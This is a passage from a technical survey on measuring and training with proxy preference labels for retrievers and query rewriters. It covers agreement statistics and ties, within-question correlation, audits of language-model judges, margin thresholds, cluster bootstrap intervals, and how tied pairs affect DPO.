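The table shows how well the three retrievers did. The first two columns give the mean reciprocal rank over the top ten results on MS MARCO, using human test labels in the first column and labels GPT-4o-mini assigned for 200 queries in the second. The third gives NDCG, a ranking score between 0 and 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top, averaged over 14 other collections. The last gives the share of Natural Questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered with an exact match, given the top five passages.

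| Training labels | MS MARCO, human test labels | MS MARCO, model test labels | Other collections | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human relevance | 0.386 | 0.837 | 0.431 | 42.8% |
| Model-judged utility | 0.353 | 0.875 | 0.453 | 44.4% |
| Answer likelihood | 0.338 | 0.757 | 0.384 | 41.1% |

The first two columns cover the same retrievers and the same collection, but the best retriever depends on which test labels are used. The utility labels look like a noisy substitute for the human labels when the test labels come from humans, and the reverse is true when they come from the model.

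On collections other than MS MARCO, the utility labels did best, even where retrieval is scored by relevance. This counts against the claim that human relevance labels transfer best, though their weaker transfer may be partly because MS MARCO has so few of them. Annotators marked an average of 1.1 passages per query, so training treats many relevant passages as negatives. The model selected an average of 2.9 and included the human choice for 85 per cent of queries. When it had to rank the passages and keep only about one, that figure fell to 72 per cent. For the other 28 per cent, the model may have erred, or it may have found a passage at least as good that the annotator never marked.

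The results for answer likelihood give more support to the defenders' worry about quirks. Those labels are the closest of the three to measured usefulness, but they did worst in every column. Zhang, Tang and colleagues suggest that the retriever relied too heavily on the answers in its training collection. The loss function is another possible cause, because the likelihood retriever learned to match a whole distribution over passages, while the other two learned to separate positives from negatives. The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

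The advantage of the utility labels wasn't tied to the model that made them. It held both when Qwen wrote the answers and when Llama, which had no part in the labelling, wrote them. Zhang, Tang and colleagues put the computing cost of the labels at $339, against an estimated $1.37 million for human annotators to label every passage in the pools.

A model's usefulness ratings are still a weak guide to how useful human readers find a page. Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025), in *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation*, used records of 50 people who did nine web search tasks and rated the usefulness of each page they opened. Outside assessors rated relevance separately. The two ratings diverged in both directions, with some relevant pages of little use and some useful pages of low relevance. The best of six language models had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with the searchers' ratings, although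 its prompt included the relevance ratings, the searchers' satisfaction and the time they spent on each page. When Dewan and colleagues supplied whole search sessions and removed the satisfaction and behaviour data, the same model's correlation fell only from 0.37 to 0.33. Its ratings seem to have depended largely on relevance and the text of the pages.

For a reranker that will serve one fixed generator, usefulness is the better reference, provided the builder measures it over several answers or phrasings, because one good answer may be luck. A retriever that will stay in use after its generator is replaced benefits more from labels that don't depend on any single model's answers. Human relevance labels meet that condition, but the MS MARCO results suggest that careful labelling by a model can sometimes produce better ones.

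### Different orders for the same queries

The three references can also disagree about search queries. The rewrite that is clearest to a person may differ from the one that retrieves the best passages, and either may differ from the one that leads to the best answer. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Self-Consistent Preference Alignment for Query Rewriting in Conversational Search*, scored the same rewrites for all three qualities. Their method, MSPA-CQR, scores each rewrite by its agreement with the others, so it needs no gold passages or known answers.

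A language model first samples $K$ rewrites of a conversational question. The rewriting score is a rewrite's average similarity in meaning to the other rewrites, plus a bonus for length that favours complete questions. The response score is the average similarity between the answer written for that rewrite and the answers written for the others. For retrieval, the score counts shared passages:

$$\mathrm{RT}_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} |P_i \cap P_j|$$

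Here $P_i$ is the set of 100 passages that BM25 returns for rewrite $i$. For each of the three scores, the highest-scoring rewrite is the winner of a preference pair and the lowest-scoring rewrite is the loser.

On TopiOCQA, the rankings of rewrites by rewriting score and by retrieval score had a Kendall's tau of only 0.36. If neither ranking contains ties, the two disagree on the order of about 32% of pairs. Anyone who took the retrieval ranking as the reference would therefore consider about that share of the rewriting labels reversed.

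A rewriter trained on those labels nevertheless retrieved gold passages slightly better than rewriters trained on the other two preferences. With a dense retriever on TopiOCQA, the rewriting preference alone gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.381, against 0.377 for the response preference and 0.373 for the retrieval preference. The gaps are small, but a ranking that was one-third noise should have done visibly worse. Cao and colleagues attribute the retrieval preference's lower score to passages that don't match the intent of the question.

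All three scores measure self-consistency, so they can favor rewrites that share the same mistake. If most rewrites take "it" to mean the wrong album, they will resemble one another and retrieve much the same passages. The one rewrite that names the right album then scores lowest and becomes the loser, which reverses the correct preference. The response score is also limited as a measure of usefulness because the model writes each answer from the rewrite without seeing any passages. Adding the top three passages to the prompt required much more computation and raised the full system's mean reciprocal rank only from 0.414 to 0.418.

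Cao and colleagues defend the scores by comparing them with measured performance, and report Kendall correlations of 0.74 to 0.84. They measure retrieval performance against gold passages, which supports using the retrieval score as a proxy for relevance. They measure response performance by word overlap with a reference answer, so a true answer can be rejected for its wording, as with the $F_1$ score.

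### Keeping the references apart

Labels that are each correct by their own reference can still conflict when they share a dataset. The same rewrite of a question may be preferred in the retrieval pair and rejected in the rewriting pair. If both pairs have the same input, the loss pushes that rewrite's probability up for one pair and down for the other, as it would if one of the labels were wrong.

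MSPA-CQR avoids this conflict by putting a tag for rewriting, retrieval or response before the input, which lets the model learn three separate preferences instead of a compromise between them. After training, the system writes one query for each tag and searches with all three joined together. When Cao and colleagues removed the tags and joined three sampled queries instead, mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.414 to 0.392.

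Zhang, Tang and colleagues found a similar conflict between human relevance labels and model-judged utility. Training on utility labels alone gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.351 on the human test labels in a comparable setting. Mixing in 20 per cent of the human labels lowered it to 0.332, even though these were the same kind of labels as those in the test. Training on the utility labels first and then on that 20 per cent raised it to 0.382, close to the 0.386 from training on all the human labels.

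*MaFeRw* (2025), another method for training query rewriters, trains a separate reward model on each of three signals: similarity to the gold document, retrieval ranking, and overlap between the generated and known answers. It combines the models' scores only when it trains the rewriter.

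## Measuring disagreement between two sets of preference labels

Once a builder has chosen a reference order, they can count how often the proxy disagrees with it. Suppose a team has 100 questions with five documents each, which gives ten pairs per question and 1,000 pairs in all. The proxy scores each document by one generated answer. For the reference, the team measures each document's usefulness by running the generator with it many times, and treats two documents as tied when the difference is too small to matter. The proxy and the reference can each rank the first document higher, rank the second higher or tie the two, so a pair has nine possible outcomes. The counts below are invented.

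| Reference | Proxy: first better | Proxy: tie | Proxy: second better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First better | 180 | 75 | 45 | 300 |
| Tie | 125 | 150 | 125 | 400 |
| Second better | 45 | 75 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 350 | 300 | 350 | 1,000 |

The proxy and the reference rank the same document higher in 360 pairs (agreeing) and opposite documents higher in 90 (reversed). Another 150 pairs are tied only by the proxy (missed), 250 only by the reference (spurious) and 150 by both (jointly tied). The table is symmetric because the team presented the documents in shuffled order.

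If the team discards every pair that the proxy ties, 700 pairs remain for training. Of these, 51 per cent are right, 13 per cent are reversed and 36 per cent are spurious. If the team instead picks the winner of each tied pair by coin flip, all 1,000 pairs are used for training. Half of the missed pairs are then right and half are reversed, which brings the totals to 435 right, 165 reversed and 400 spurious labels.

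### One table, several statistics

Let $A$, $R$, $M$, $S$ and $T$ be the numbers of agreeing, reversed, missed, spurious and jointly tied pairs. The usual agreement statistics all come from these five counts, but they suggest very different levels of agreement for the same labels.

| Statistic | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | $A/(A+R)$ | 80% |
| Flip rate | $R/(A+R)$ | 20% |
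| Goodman–Kruskal gamma | $(A-R)/(A+R)$ | 0.60 |
| Tie-adjusted agreement | $(A+M/2)/(A+R+M)$ | 72.5% |
| Kendall's tau-b | $(A-R)/\sqrt{(A+R+S)(A+R+M)}$ | 0.42 |
| Three-way agreement | $(A+T)/1000$ | 51% |
| Three-way Cohen's kappa | see below | 0.27 |
| Share of training pairs that are right | $A/(A+R+S)$ | 51% |

Sign agreement, the flip rate and gamma cover only the 450 pairs that have a strict preference in both sets of labels. Any one of these measures determines the other two, so reporting one is enough. Labelling a proxy's doubtful pairs as ties improves all three measures without increasing the number of pairs ordered correctly.

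Tie-adjusted agreement gives half credit for each missed pair, so it equals the proxy's expected accuracy on the pairs the reference orders if coin flips break the proxy's ties. It leaves out the 400 pairs that the reference ties, so it would be 72.5 per cent no matter how many of those the proxy orders.

Tau-b counts both kinds of one-sided tie but treats them alike. Swapping the example's counts to 250 missed and 150 spurious pairs would leave tau-b at 0.42, but the training set would shrink from 700 pairs to 600, and the spurious share would fall from 36 to 25 per cent. Ties also prevent a simple conversion from tau to the share of reversed pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.42 would mean that 29 per cent of pairs were reversed, whereas the flip rate here is 20 per cent.

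*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) recommends three-way agreement, which counts a joint tie as a success. The paper is about machine translation, where researchers compare automatic quality scores with human ones. Its example of the problem has six items with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric ties the four lowest items correctly but swaps the top two, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another ranks all six in a strict order without reversing any pair, but it gets six pairs wrong by separating the four tied items. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77, and gamma is perfect for the second. Three-way agreement is 93 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second.

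Three-way agreement also has a weakness, because a metric can score fairly well by calling every pair a tie when ties are common. In the English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, 53 per cent of pairs had tied human scores. A metric that calls everything a tie therefore scored 53.4 per cent, while the best real metric reached only 60.5. In the invented example, a proxy that ties every pair would score 40 per cent, compared with 51 for the actual proxy, but would supply no training data.

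Cohen's kappa corrects three-way agreement for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large evaluation of language models as judges, uses the standard definition:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.51. The expected agreement $p_e$ is the agreement two raters would reach if they labelled at random but kept their own proportions of each label. The reference's proportions are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and the proxy's are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. So $p_e$ is 0.105 + 0.12 + 0.105 = 0.33, and kappa is 0.27.

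That kappa value depends on shuffling the presentation order. Preference datasets usually store the winner first, and computing kappa from such a file can give a meaningless result. Among the 450 pairs for which both label sets pick a winner, the observed agreement is 0.8. If the pairs are shuffled, the expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.60. If the proxy's winner always comes first, the proxy's only label is "first better", so the expected agreement rises to 0.8 and kappa falls to zero.

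This is an extreme case of a known problem. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because one label dominates its validation sets, and kappa can then drop sharply even when raters agree on nearly everything. It reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK assumes that all labels are equally common, so it gives 0.60 for the 450 pairs in either order. AC1 rises from 0.60 to 0.76 when the winner comes first, so the pairs still need to be shuffled when using it.

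*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects more broadly that kappa measures the consistency of two annotators, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. That is a good reason to prefer plain error counts when the reference is true correctness. The objection is weaker when the reference is one annotator's relevance labels, because both sets of labels may be wrong and we can measure only their consistency.

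Much of the variation in published agreement figures comes from how studies handle ties. In *MindTailor* (2026), which uses language models to compare emotional-support replies, pairs of judges gave the same three-way label 66 to 76 per cent of the time, but agreed 82 to 91 per cent of the time when neither declared a tie. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) had three models grade 14,201 preference pairs for inappropriate agreement with the user. Each model tied 40 to 46 per cent of the pairs, and disagreement about ties explained much of the low kappa. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports each judge's tie rate because a judge that often answers "tie" changes both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

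The shares among the 700 surviving pairs are the most useful to someone about to train on the labels, because those pairs are the training data. Reports should also give the number of missed pairs, since a builder can make the surviving pairs look clean by discarding most of the data.

### Comparing candidates within each question

Preference labels compare only candidates for the same question, whereas a correlation over all scored documents also reflects differences between questions, which can dominate the result. Suppose two documents for an easy question have usefulness 0.9 and 0.8, and the proxy scores them 0.7 and 0.8. Two documents for a hard question have usefulness 0.2 and 0.1, and the proxy scores them 0.1 and 0.2. The proxy reverses both pairs, yet the correlation over the four documents is 0.95 because the proxy correctly gives the easy question's documents higher scores than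 the hard question's.

The covariance of the proxy score $s$ and the reference score $o$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,o) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\bar s_x, \bar o_x\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(s,o \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\bar s_x$ and $\bar o_x$ are the average scores of the candidates for question $x$. The first term measures agreement about which questions have good candidates. The second measures agreement about which candidates are better for a given question, and it is the only one that affects preference labels. In the example, the first term is 0.105 and the second is −0.0025.

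*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared 26 metrics on English–German translations. Two were controls that scored translations without using their text. One used only the source sentence and the other only a reference translation, so each gave every translation of a sentence the same score. On global correlation they ranked 13th and 15th, ahead of BLEU, a long-established metric based on word overlap, even though their average correlation within sentences was zero.

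Computing agreement within each question and then averaging across questions solves this problem, and *Fine-tuning Small Language Models as Efficient Enterprise Search Relevance Labelers* (2026) computes pairwise accuracy this way. The average weights every question equally, whereas pooling the within-question counts gives more weight to questions with more candidates, since 100 documents form 4,950 pairs and ten form 45. An estimate of the noise in a training set should weight each question by the number of pairs it contributes.

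Tau-b is undefined for a question whose candidates all tie. Software commonly drops such questions from the average, which raises a proxy's average if it ties the hard ones. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few bins, its average correlation rose by a large margin because fewer sentences were left in the average. In another comparison, the metric MaTESe beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296. Proxies that mark answers as right or wrong are especially prone to this problem because they often tie all of a question's candidates. Pooled counts avoid it because each tied pair stays in the table.

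### Landesberg's audit of a judge

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much these choices matter for a language model that scores answers. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four plausible responses from large Llama models. The main analysis excluded a fifth response, which came from a model set up to answer badly. GPT-5 gave each response a score from 0 to 100. The reference was a quality score that came with the dataset, so the study measures agreement with other imperfect labels, not with verified correctness. The responses were chat answers, but the calculation is the same for retrieved documents.

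The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 over all responses. It fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent in the reference scores, so the 0.47 correlation mostly reflected agreement about which prompts had higher-scoring responses.

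Ties were a second problem. The judge used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores and tied 66.5 per cent of pairs, against 16.1 per cent for the reference. On pairs that neither tied, they agreed 67.6 per cent of the time. With the judge's ties counted as half right, agreement was 55.2 per cent, slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Landesberg then asked what the scores were worth for choosing the best of the four responses:

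$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}$$

The judge recovered 21 per cent of the possible gain and found the best response for 31.6 per cent of prompts, compared with 25 per cent by chance. In an idealised model with normally distributed quality and no ties, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, or 27 per cent. The weak correlation therefore accounts for most of the loss. Landesberg attributes much of the remaining gap to ties.

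The choice of candidates also had a large effect. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad responses, the global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, sign agreement from 67.6 to 88.2 per cent and recovery from 21 to 67 per cent, but the judge had not improved at distinguishing the plausible responses. A flip rate measured on easy pairs therefore can't be used as the flip rate for the close pairs that a reranker or query rewriter may produce.

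On a sample of 500 prompts, five other judges all had a higher correlation globally than within prompts. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest correlations, at 0.31 globally and 0.23 within prompts. GPT-5.2 had the highest, at 0.87 and 0.70, with 69 per cent recovery. Rescaling the scores to match the reference more closely raised the global correlation by about 23 per cent on average but barely changed recovery. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order also keeps the same preferences, so it can't correct a reversed pair.

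Landesberg also tested the judge on mathematics problems from an existing benchmark, using the correctness of each answer as the reference. Only 30 per cent of the variance in correctness lay between problems, so the global correlation was less misleading. It was 0.38, compared with 0.30 within problems. The objective reference narrowed this gap, but the judge was still not a good selector, with a recovery of 30 per cent.

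Showing the judge both responses and asking which is better may reduce ties. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. The share of ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent, and tie-adjusted agreement rose from 60.5 to 80.6 per cent. Some pairs had tied when scored separately even though the reference ranked one response higher. Direct comparison produced a preference in 97.9 per cent of these pairs and matched the reference in 78.5 per cent. The judge could evidently distinguish many responses that it had scored equally. The sample included 500 easy pairs with a bad response, which raised the overall figures.

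The advantage disappeared when the judge had to choose among four responses by comparing all six pairs. The table gives recovery in each test.

| Test | Judge | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of four, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Direct comparison also used more than twice as many tokens in both best-of-four tests. These tests are small, and GPT-5's 79.8 per cent is so far above its 21 per cent in the main study that the two settings can't be closely comparable. The tests still rule out a general claim that comparing pairs beats scoring. A builder who wants to switch methods should test the change on candidates like those that will supply the training pairs.

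### Relevance judgements compared pair by pair

A comparison of retrieval labels shows the same difference between overall agreement and agreement on individual pairs. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) had GPT-4o give documents yes/no relevance labels, graded labels, and scores for how many separate points of information they covered. GPT-4o also compared documents in pairs. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and the pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed.

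The human labels came from four test collections with four relevance grades. Arabzadeh and Clarke sorted each query's documents into three groups, best known, acceptable and unacceptable, and only paired documents from different groups. For each pair, they recorded whether the model agreed with the human order, disagreed with it or tied the two documents.

Direct comparison agreed with the human order in 91 per cent of pairs of best and unacceptable documents, and in 71 per cent of the harder pairs of best and acceptable documents. Graded labels reached 79 per cent on the easier pairs. Yes/no labels tied 77 per cent of the harder pairs because they cannot rank two documents that both pass, so they can have agreed with the human order in at most 23 per cent.

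However, yes/no labels were among the best for ranking whole search systems. Arabzadeh and Clarke ranked the systems entered in three retrieval competitions, once from human labels and once from the model's. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.87, 0.92 and 0.90 for yes/no labels, and 0.91, 0.85 and 0.82 for direct comparison. A ranking of systems averages over many queries, so missed pairs and random errors can cancel out. The human ranking also used relevance grades, which may favour methods that label single documents. Ranking systems well therefore doesn't show that a labelling method makes good preference pairs.

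Arabzadeh and Clarke left out pairs with the same human grade because four grades are too few to establish that two documents are equally relevant. If the model prefers one of them, the preference may reflect a real difference or be a mistake. Their figures therefore cover agreeing, reversed and missed pairs but can't be used to count the spurious pairs a method creates. Similarly, some of the 250 spurious pairs in the invented example may be correct preferences if the team measured usefulness coarsely.

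### Margin thresholds and pair difficulty

A builder can remove doubtful pairs by requiring a minimum margin between the proxy's scores, as AdaQR does with its threshold of 0.1. Raising the threshold removes labels but never corrects them. Agreeing and reversed pairs that fall below it become missed pairs, and spurious pairs become joint ties. The table continues the invented example with two thresholds, assuming errors are most common at small margins.

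| | No threshold | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing pairs | 360 | 300 | 150 |
| Reversed pairs | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Missed pairs | 150 | 260 | 440 |
| Spurious pairs | 250 | 80 | 20 |
| Jointly tied pairs | 150 | 320 | 380 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| Tie-adjusted agreement | 72.5% | 72% | 62% |
| Tau-b | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Pairs that reach training | 700 | 420 | 180 |
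| Share of those that are right | 51% | 71% | 83% |

The training set has 700 pairs with no threshold, about half of them right, and 180 pairs with the high threshold, most of them right, yet tau-b is nearly the same for both. The flip rate falls steadily as the threshold rises, but it doesn't reflect the loss of 210 of the 360 right pairs. How many pairs are worth losing depends on how training handles ties and noise, so agreement statistics alone can't determine the best threshold.

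If the margin is unrelated to errors, filtering pairs by a margin threshold discards data without lowering the flip rate. In Landesberg's data, the correlation between the judge's margin and the correctness of its choice was only 0.06. That margin was the gap between the two highest scores, and it was zero for 99 per cent of prompts, so margins from a proxy with finer scores might predict errors better. A builder can check whether the margin predicts errors by computing the flip rate separately for small and large margins.

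A threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another. Deutsch and colleagues searched for the threshold that gave each metric the highest three-way agreement. For one metric on English–German translations, using the threshold from a different year changed agreement by about 2 per cent. On Chinese–English translations the threshold did not transfer, probably because human scores were tied for 23 per cent of pairs in one year and 41 per cent in the other. They tuned the threshold on the test data, which is reasonable for comparing metrics that tie often with metrics that rarely do. But tuning and measuring on the same questions makes the labels look better than they are, so estimating the noise rate of future labels requires a threshold set on separate questions.

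Tie thresholds also make agreement figures from different papers hard to compare unless each paper states its threshold. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains models for conversations with people who have dementia, states a tie threshold of 0.05 for the difference in quality scores from which it derives preferences. It reports 81.3 per cent pairwise accuracy and a kappa of 0.64 against the majority vote of three human annotators.

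Margins in the reference labels matter too, because some reversals are more serious than others. Brocai and Becker (2026) point out in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing the label on a pair whose true rewards differ by $\Delta$ changes its log-likelihood by exactly $|\Delta|$. A reversal between near-equals is expected and has little effect on the likelihood, whereas one between candidates that are far apart is strong evidence of a fault in the judge. In their simulation, every judge matched the human choice in exactly 60 per cent of pairs, but judges whose mistakes fell on the far-apart pairs recovered the overall ranking much less accurately.

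They then tested six language models as judges on two sets of texts, one rated for readability and one of student essays. When the test used only the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps between human scores, a judge's consistency after the two texts swapped places predicted how well it ranked the texts, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For the quarter with the smallest gaps, the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Neither figure is precise, because there were only twelve combinations of model and text set.

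Brocai and Becker conclude that far-apart pairs deserve most attention, whereas Landesberg advises testing on candidates that are close in quality. Close pairs matter most when a system has to choose among several good candidates, and far-apart pairs matter most when it needs a rough order from best to worst. Reporting the flip rate by the size of the reference gap covers both uses.

### Intervals that resample whole questions

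The 1,000 pairs in the invented example are not independent. Five documents give ten pairs, and each document appears in four of them, so one bad score can reverse four labels. The generator may also know the answer to a question or misunderstand the question, and either affects all ten pairs.

If the 450 pairs that both sides order are independent, the 95 per cent interval around the 20 per cent flip rate is about ±3.7 percentage points. If $m$ pairs come from each question and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of roughly $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 4.5 pairs per question and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 2.05, and the interval widens to ±5.3 points.

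A cluster bootstrap accounts for $\rho$ without the team having to know its value. The team draws 100 questions from its 100, with replacement, and keeps all the pairs from each question drawn. It recomputes the five counts and every rate, then repeats the whole process at least 1,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results for each rate is its interval. Landesberg used this method, resampling whole prompts 1,000 times.

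*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) is a benchmark that compares research proposals written by language models, using 1,200 pairs from 200 groups of four proposals. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs widened the four models' intervals by 11 to 27 per cent, but the models' order stayed the same in all 10,000 draws.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples within each cluster as well and gives more conservative intervals. It suits preference pairs less well because a document drawn twice forms a pair with itself. Such a pair is always a joint tie, so the procedure inflates the number of ties. With a cluster bootstrap, if the sample contains no reversed pairs, neither does any resample, and the interval for the flip rate contains only zero. The same paper proposes adding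 an artificial cluster to the pool before resampling, which could prevent that.

### What to report

A short report on a set of proxy labels needs the following:

1. The reference order, how the team obtained it, and the difference below which it ties two candidates. If reference labels exist for only part of the data, the report also explains how the team chose that part.
2. The source of the candidates, the threshold on the proxy's margin, and whether the team set that threshold on separate questions.
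3. The five counts, with all comparisons made within questions, and the number of questions that yield no training pair.
4. The flip rate, and the shares of right, reversed and spurious labels among the pairs that reach training. If training includes pairs that the proxy ties, tie-adjusted agreement belongs here too.
5. The flip rate for small and large reference gaps, if the reference has more than two levels.
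6. Intervals for all these rates from a bootstrap over whole questions.

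## What tied pairs mean and how to train on them

In the invented example, the proxy tied 300 pairs, of which half were joint ties and half were missed pairs. The proxy's scores look the same in both groups, so a builder who wants to do more than discard all 300 has to find out why the scores were equal.

### Four causes of a tie

Sometimes the candidates really are equally good. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, give an example from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 scored. Two answers to a question about Ninette de Valois both describe her as a ballet dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet in London, and GPT-4 gave each of them 8.5. A widely used version of the dataset that stores only pairs records a spurious preference for one of the answers.

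A coarse scale can tie candidates that differ in quality. For example, correct/incorrect scoring can't distinguish a document that states the answer outright from one that only hints at it. Even on a scale from 0 to 100, Landesberg's judge tied two-thirds of its pairs. Sampling more answers per document, or comparing the two documents directly, can reveal a difference.

A language model that compares two documents may also choose by position, so that its choice changes when the documents are swapped. Arabzadeh and Clarke counted such a change as a tie, but it can happen whether the documents are equal or very unequal in quality.

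Finally, the generator may give the same answer whichever document it reads. Running it once with no document helps to explain the tie. If it answers correctly without one, the tie is probably right as a measure of usefulness. If it fails with every document, either none of them contains the evidence or this generator can't use it, in which case a stronger generator might separate the pair.

### Contradictory verdicts

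Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured how often judges contradict themselves. They used passages that human assessors had graded from 0 to 3 for the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a long-running series of retrieval competitions. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had to pick one passage from each pair, in both orders. The passages in each pair came from different groups (best, acceptable or unacceptable), so every tie meant that the judge had missed a difference in the human grades. The table gives the results for 2019.

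| Judge | Right in both orders | Contradictory | Wrong in both orders | Right when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 87.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 92.7% |

Over both years, the judges tied 24 to 45 per cent of pairs and preferred the worse passage in 4 to 10 per cent. Their accuracy was 50 to 61 per cent with ties counted as failures, and 85 to 93 per cent with ties excluded. The lowest tie rate is probably a misprint, because that model's correct, tied and wrong verdicts add up to only 94 per cent. A tie rate of 30 per cent would bring the total to 100.

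The models contradicted themselves on nearly a third of pairs even when the pair contained a best passage and an unacceptable one. Larger judges may do better. In Arabzadeh and Clarke's test, GPT-4o contradicted itself on at most 9 per cent of such pairs.

Yu and colleagues interpret a contradiction as the model treating the two passages as equally relevant, but their confidence figures count against this. In about 75 per cent of the contradictory pairs, the model gave its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders, whereas a judge that saw no difference should have stayed near 0.5. These ties mostly reflect a preference for a position, not a judgement of the passages. Confidence also doesn't help to find errors among the consistent verdicts. On the 2019 data, Gemma's confidence averaged 0.979 when it was right and 0.963 when it was wrong.

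Asking about each pair in only one order halves the number of questions, but position then decides the label of every contradictory pair. If the order is random, half of those labels are right. Gemma's 2019 labels would then be 72 per cent right and 28 per cent reversed, instead of 6 per cent reversed and 44 per cent tied. If the retriever's top document always comes first, the errors also depend on the retriever's ranking.

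### Ties that a finer comparison can break

Documents that tie on a coarse scale often differ in quality. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the same documents in two ways. In one, the model answered five yes/no questions about each document, such as whether the document directly answers the query. The document's score was its share of yes answers. In the other, the model scored documents relative to one another in groups of ten. A Bradley–Terry model combined the group scores into a single ranking, which the paper calls a tournament.

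The researchers then selected pairs with exactly the same share of yes answers where people had ranked one item above the other, keeping only pairs that could change a top-ten list. Random guessing would match the human order on half of these pairs. The tournament matched the official TREC assessors on 67.1 per cent of 26,730 pairs and a panel of paid annotators on 68.0 per cent of 256. On ViDoRe v3, a benchmark of document pages, it matched the human grades on 66.0 per cent of 16,187 pairs.

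Breaking these ties with the tournament would therefore give a flip rate of about a third, well above the tournament's 13 to 17 per cent on all the TREC pairs that the assessors ordered. Some of the disagreement comes from the human grades. Two other people had regraded the 2019 passages, and on the tied pairs that they ordered, the tournament agreed with them 75.7 per cent of the time and the official grades only 70.0 per cent. The test leaves out pairs that the assessors tied, so it can't measure how many spurious pairs the tournament would add.

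### The harm from missed and spurious pairs

If the builder drops ties, a missed pair never reaches the model. The cost is lost information, and some questions lose more than others. Take Chang and colleagues' correctness rule, which skips a question if all ten documents lead to the same outcome. If each document leads to a correct answer with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the question yields a pair with probability

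$$1 - p^{10} - (1-p)^{10}.$$

This is 99.8 per cent for $p = 0.5$, but 40 per cent for $p = 0.95$ or $p = 0.05$, and 10 per cent for $p = 0.99$ or $p = 0.01$. The remaining questions are mostly of medium difficulty for that generator. Losing the easy ones matters little while the generator stays the same, but losing the hard ones is worse because good documents for them may be rare and especially valuable.

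A spurious pair enters training with one candidate labelled the winner, although the true preference probability is one half. If the winner is random, the labels on many similar pairs cancel out, and the average loss is lowest when the trained model's margin is zero. If the longer candidate instead wins 70 per cent of spurious pairs, the average loss on them is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, in favour of the longer candidate. Unless the model can distinguish spurious pairs from the rest, it will also tend to shift the margin towards the longer candidate in pairs where the shorter one is better.

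Yu and colleagues found a bias of this kind when they had another model shorten passages without changing the meaning, and the judges gave the shortened versions lower relevance grades. Pairing a passage with its shortened version would therefore create a spurious preference, usually for the longer text.

DPO can amplify such a bias. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the policy that DPO would reach with ideal training:

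$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the probability that a label prefers $y_w$. When $\gamma$ is 0.5, the last factor is 1 and the policy keeps the reference policy's ratio. When $\gamma$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is about 4,800. Real training stops far short of this limit, but it moves the policy in the same direction.

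### Dropping ties

Dropping ties is common. Chen and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO, and Qwen2's developers paired only the best and worst of several responses.

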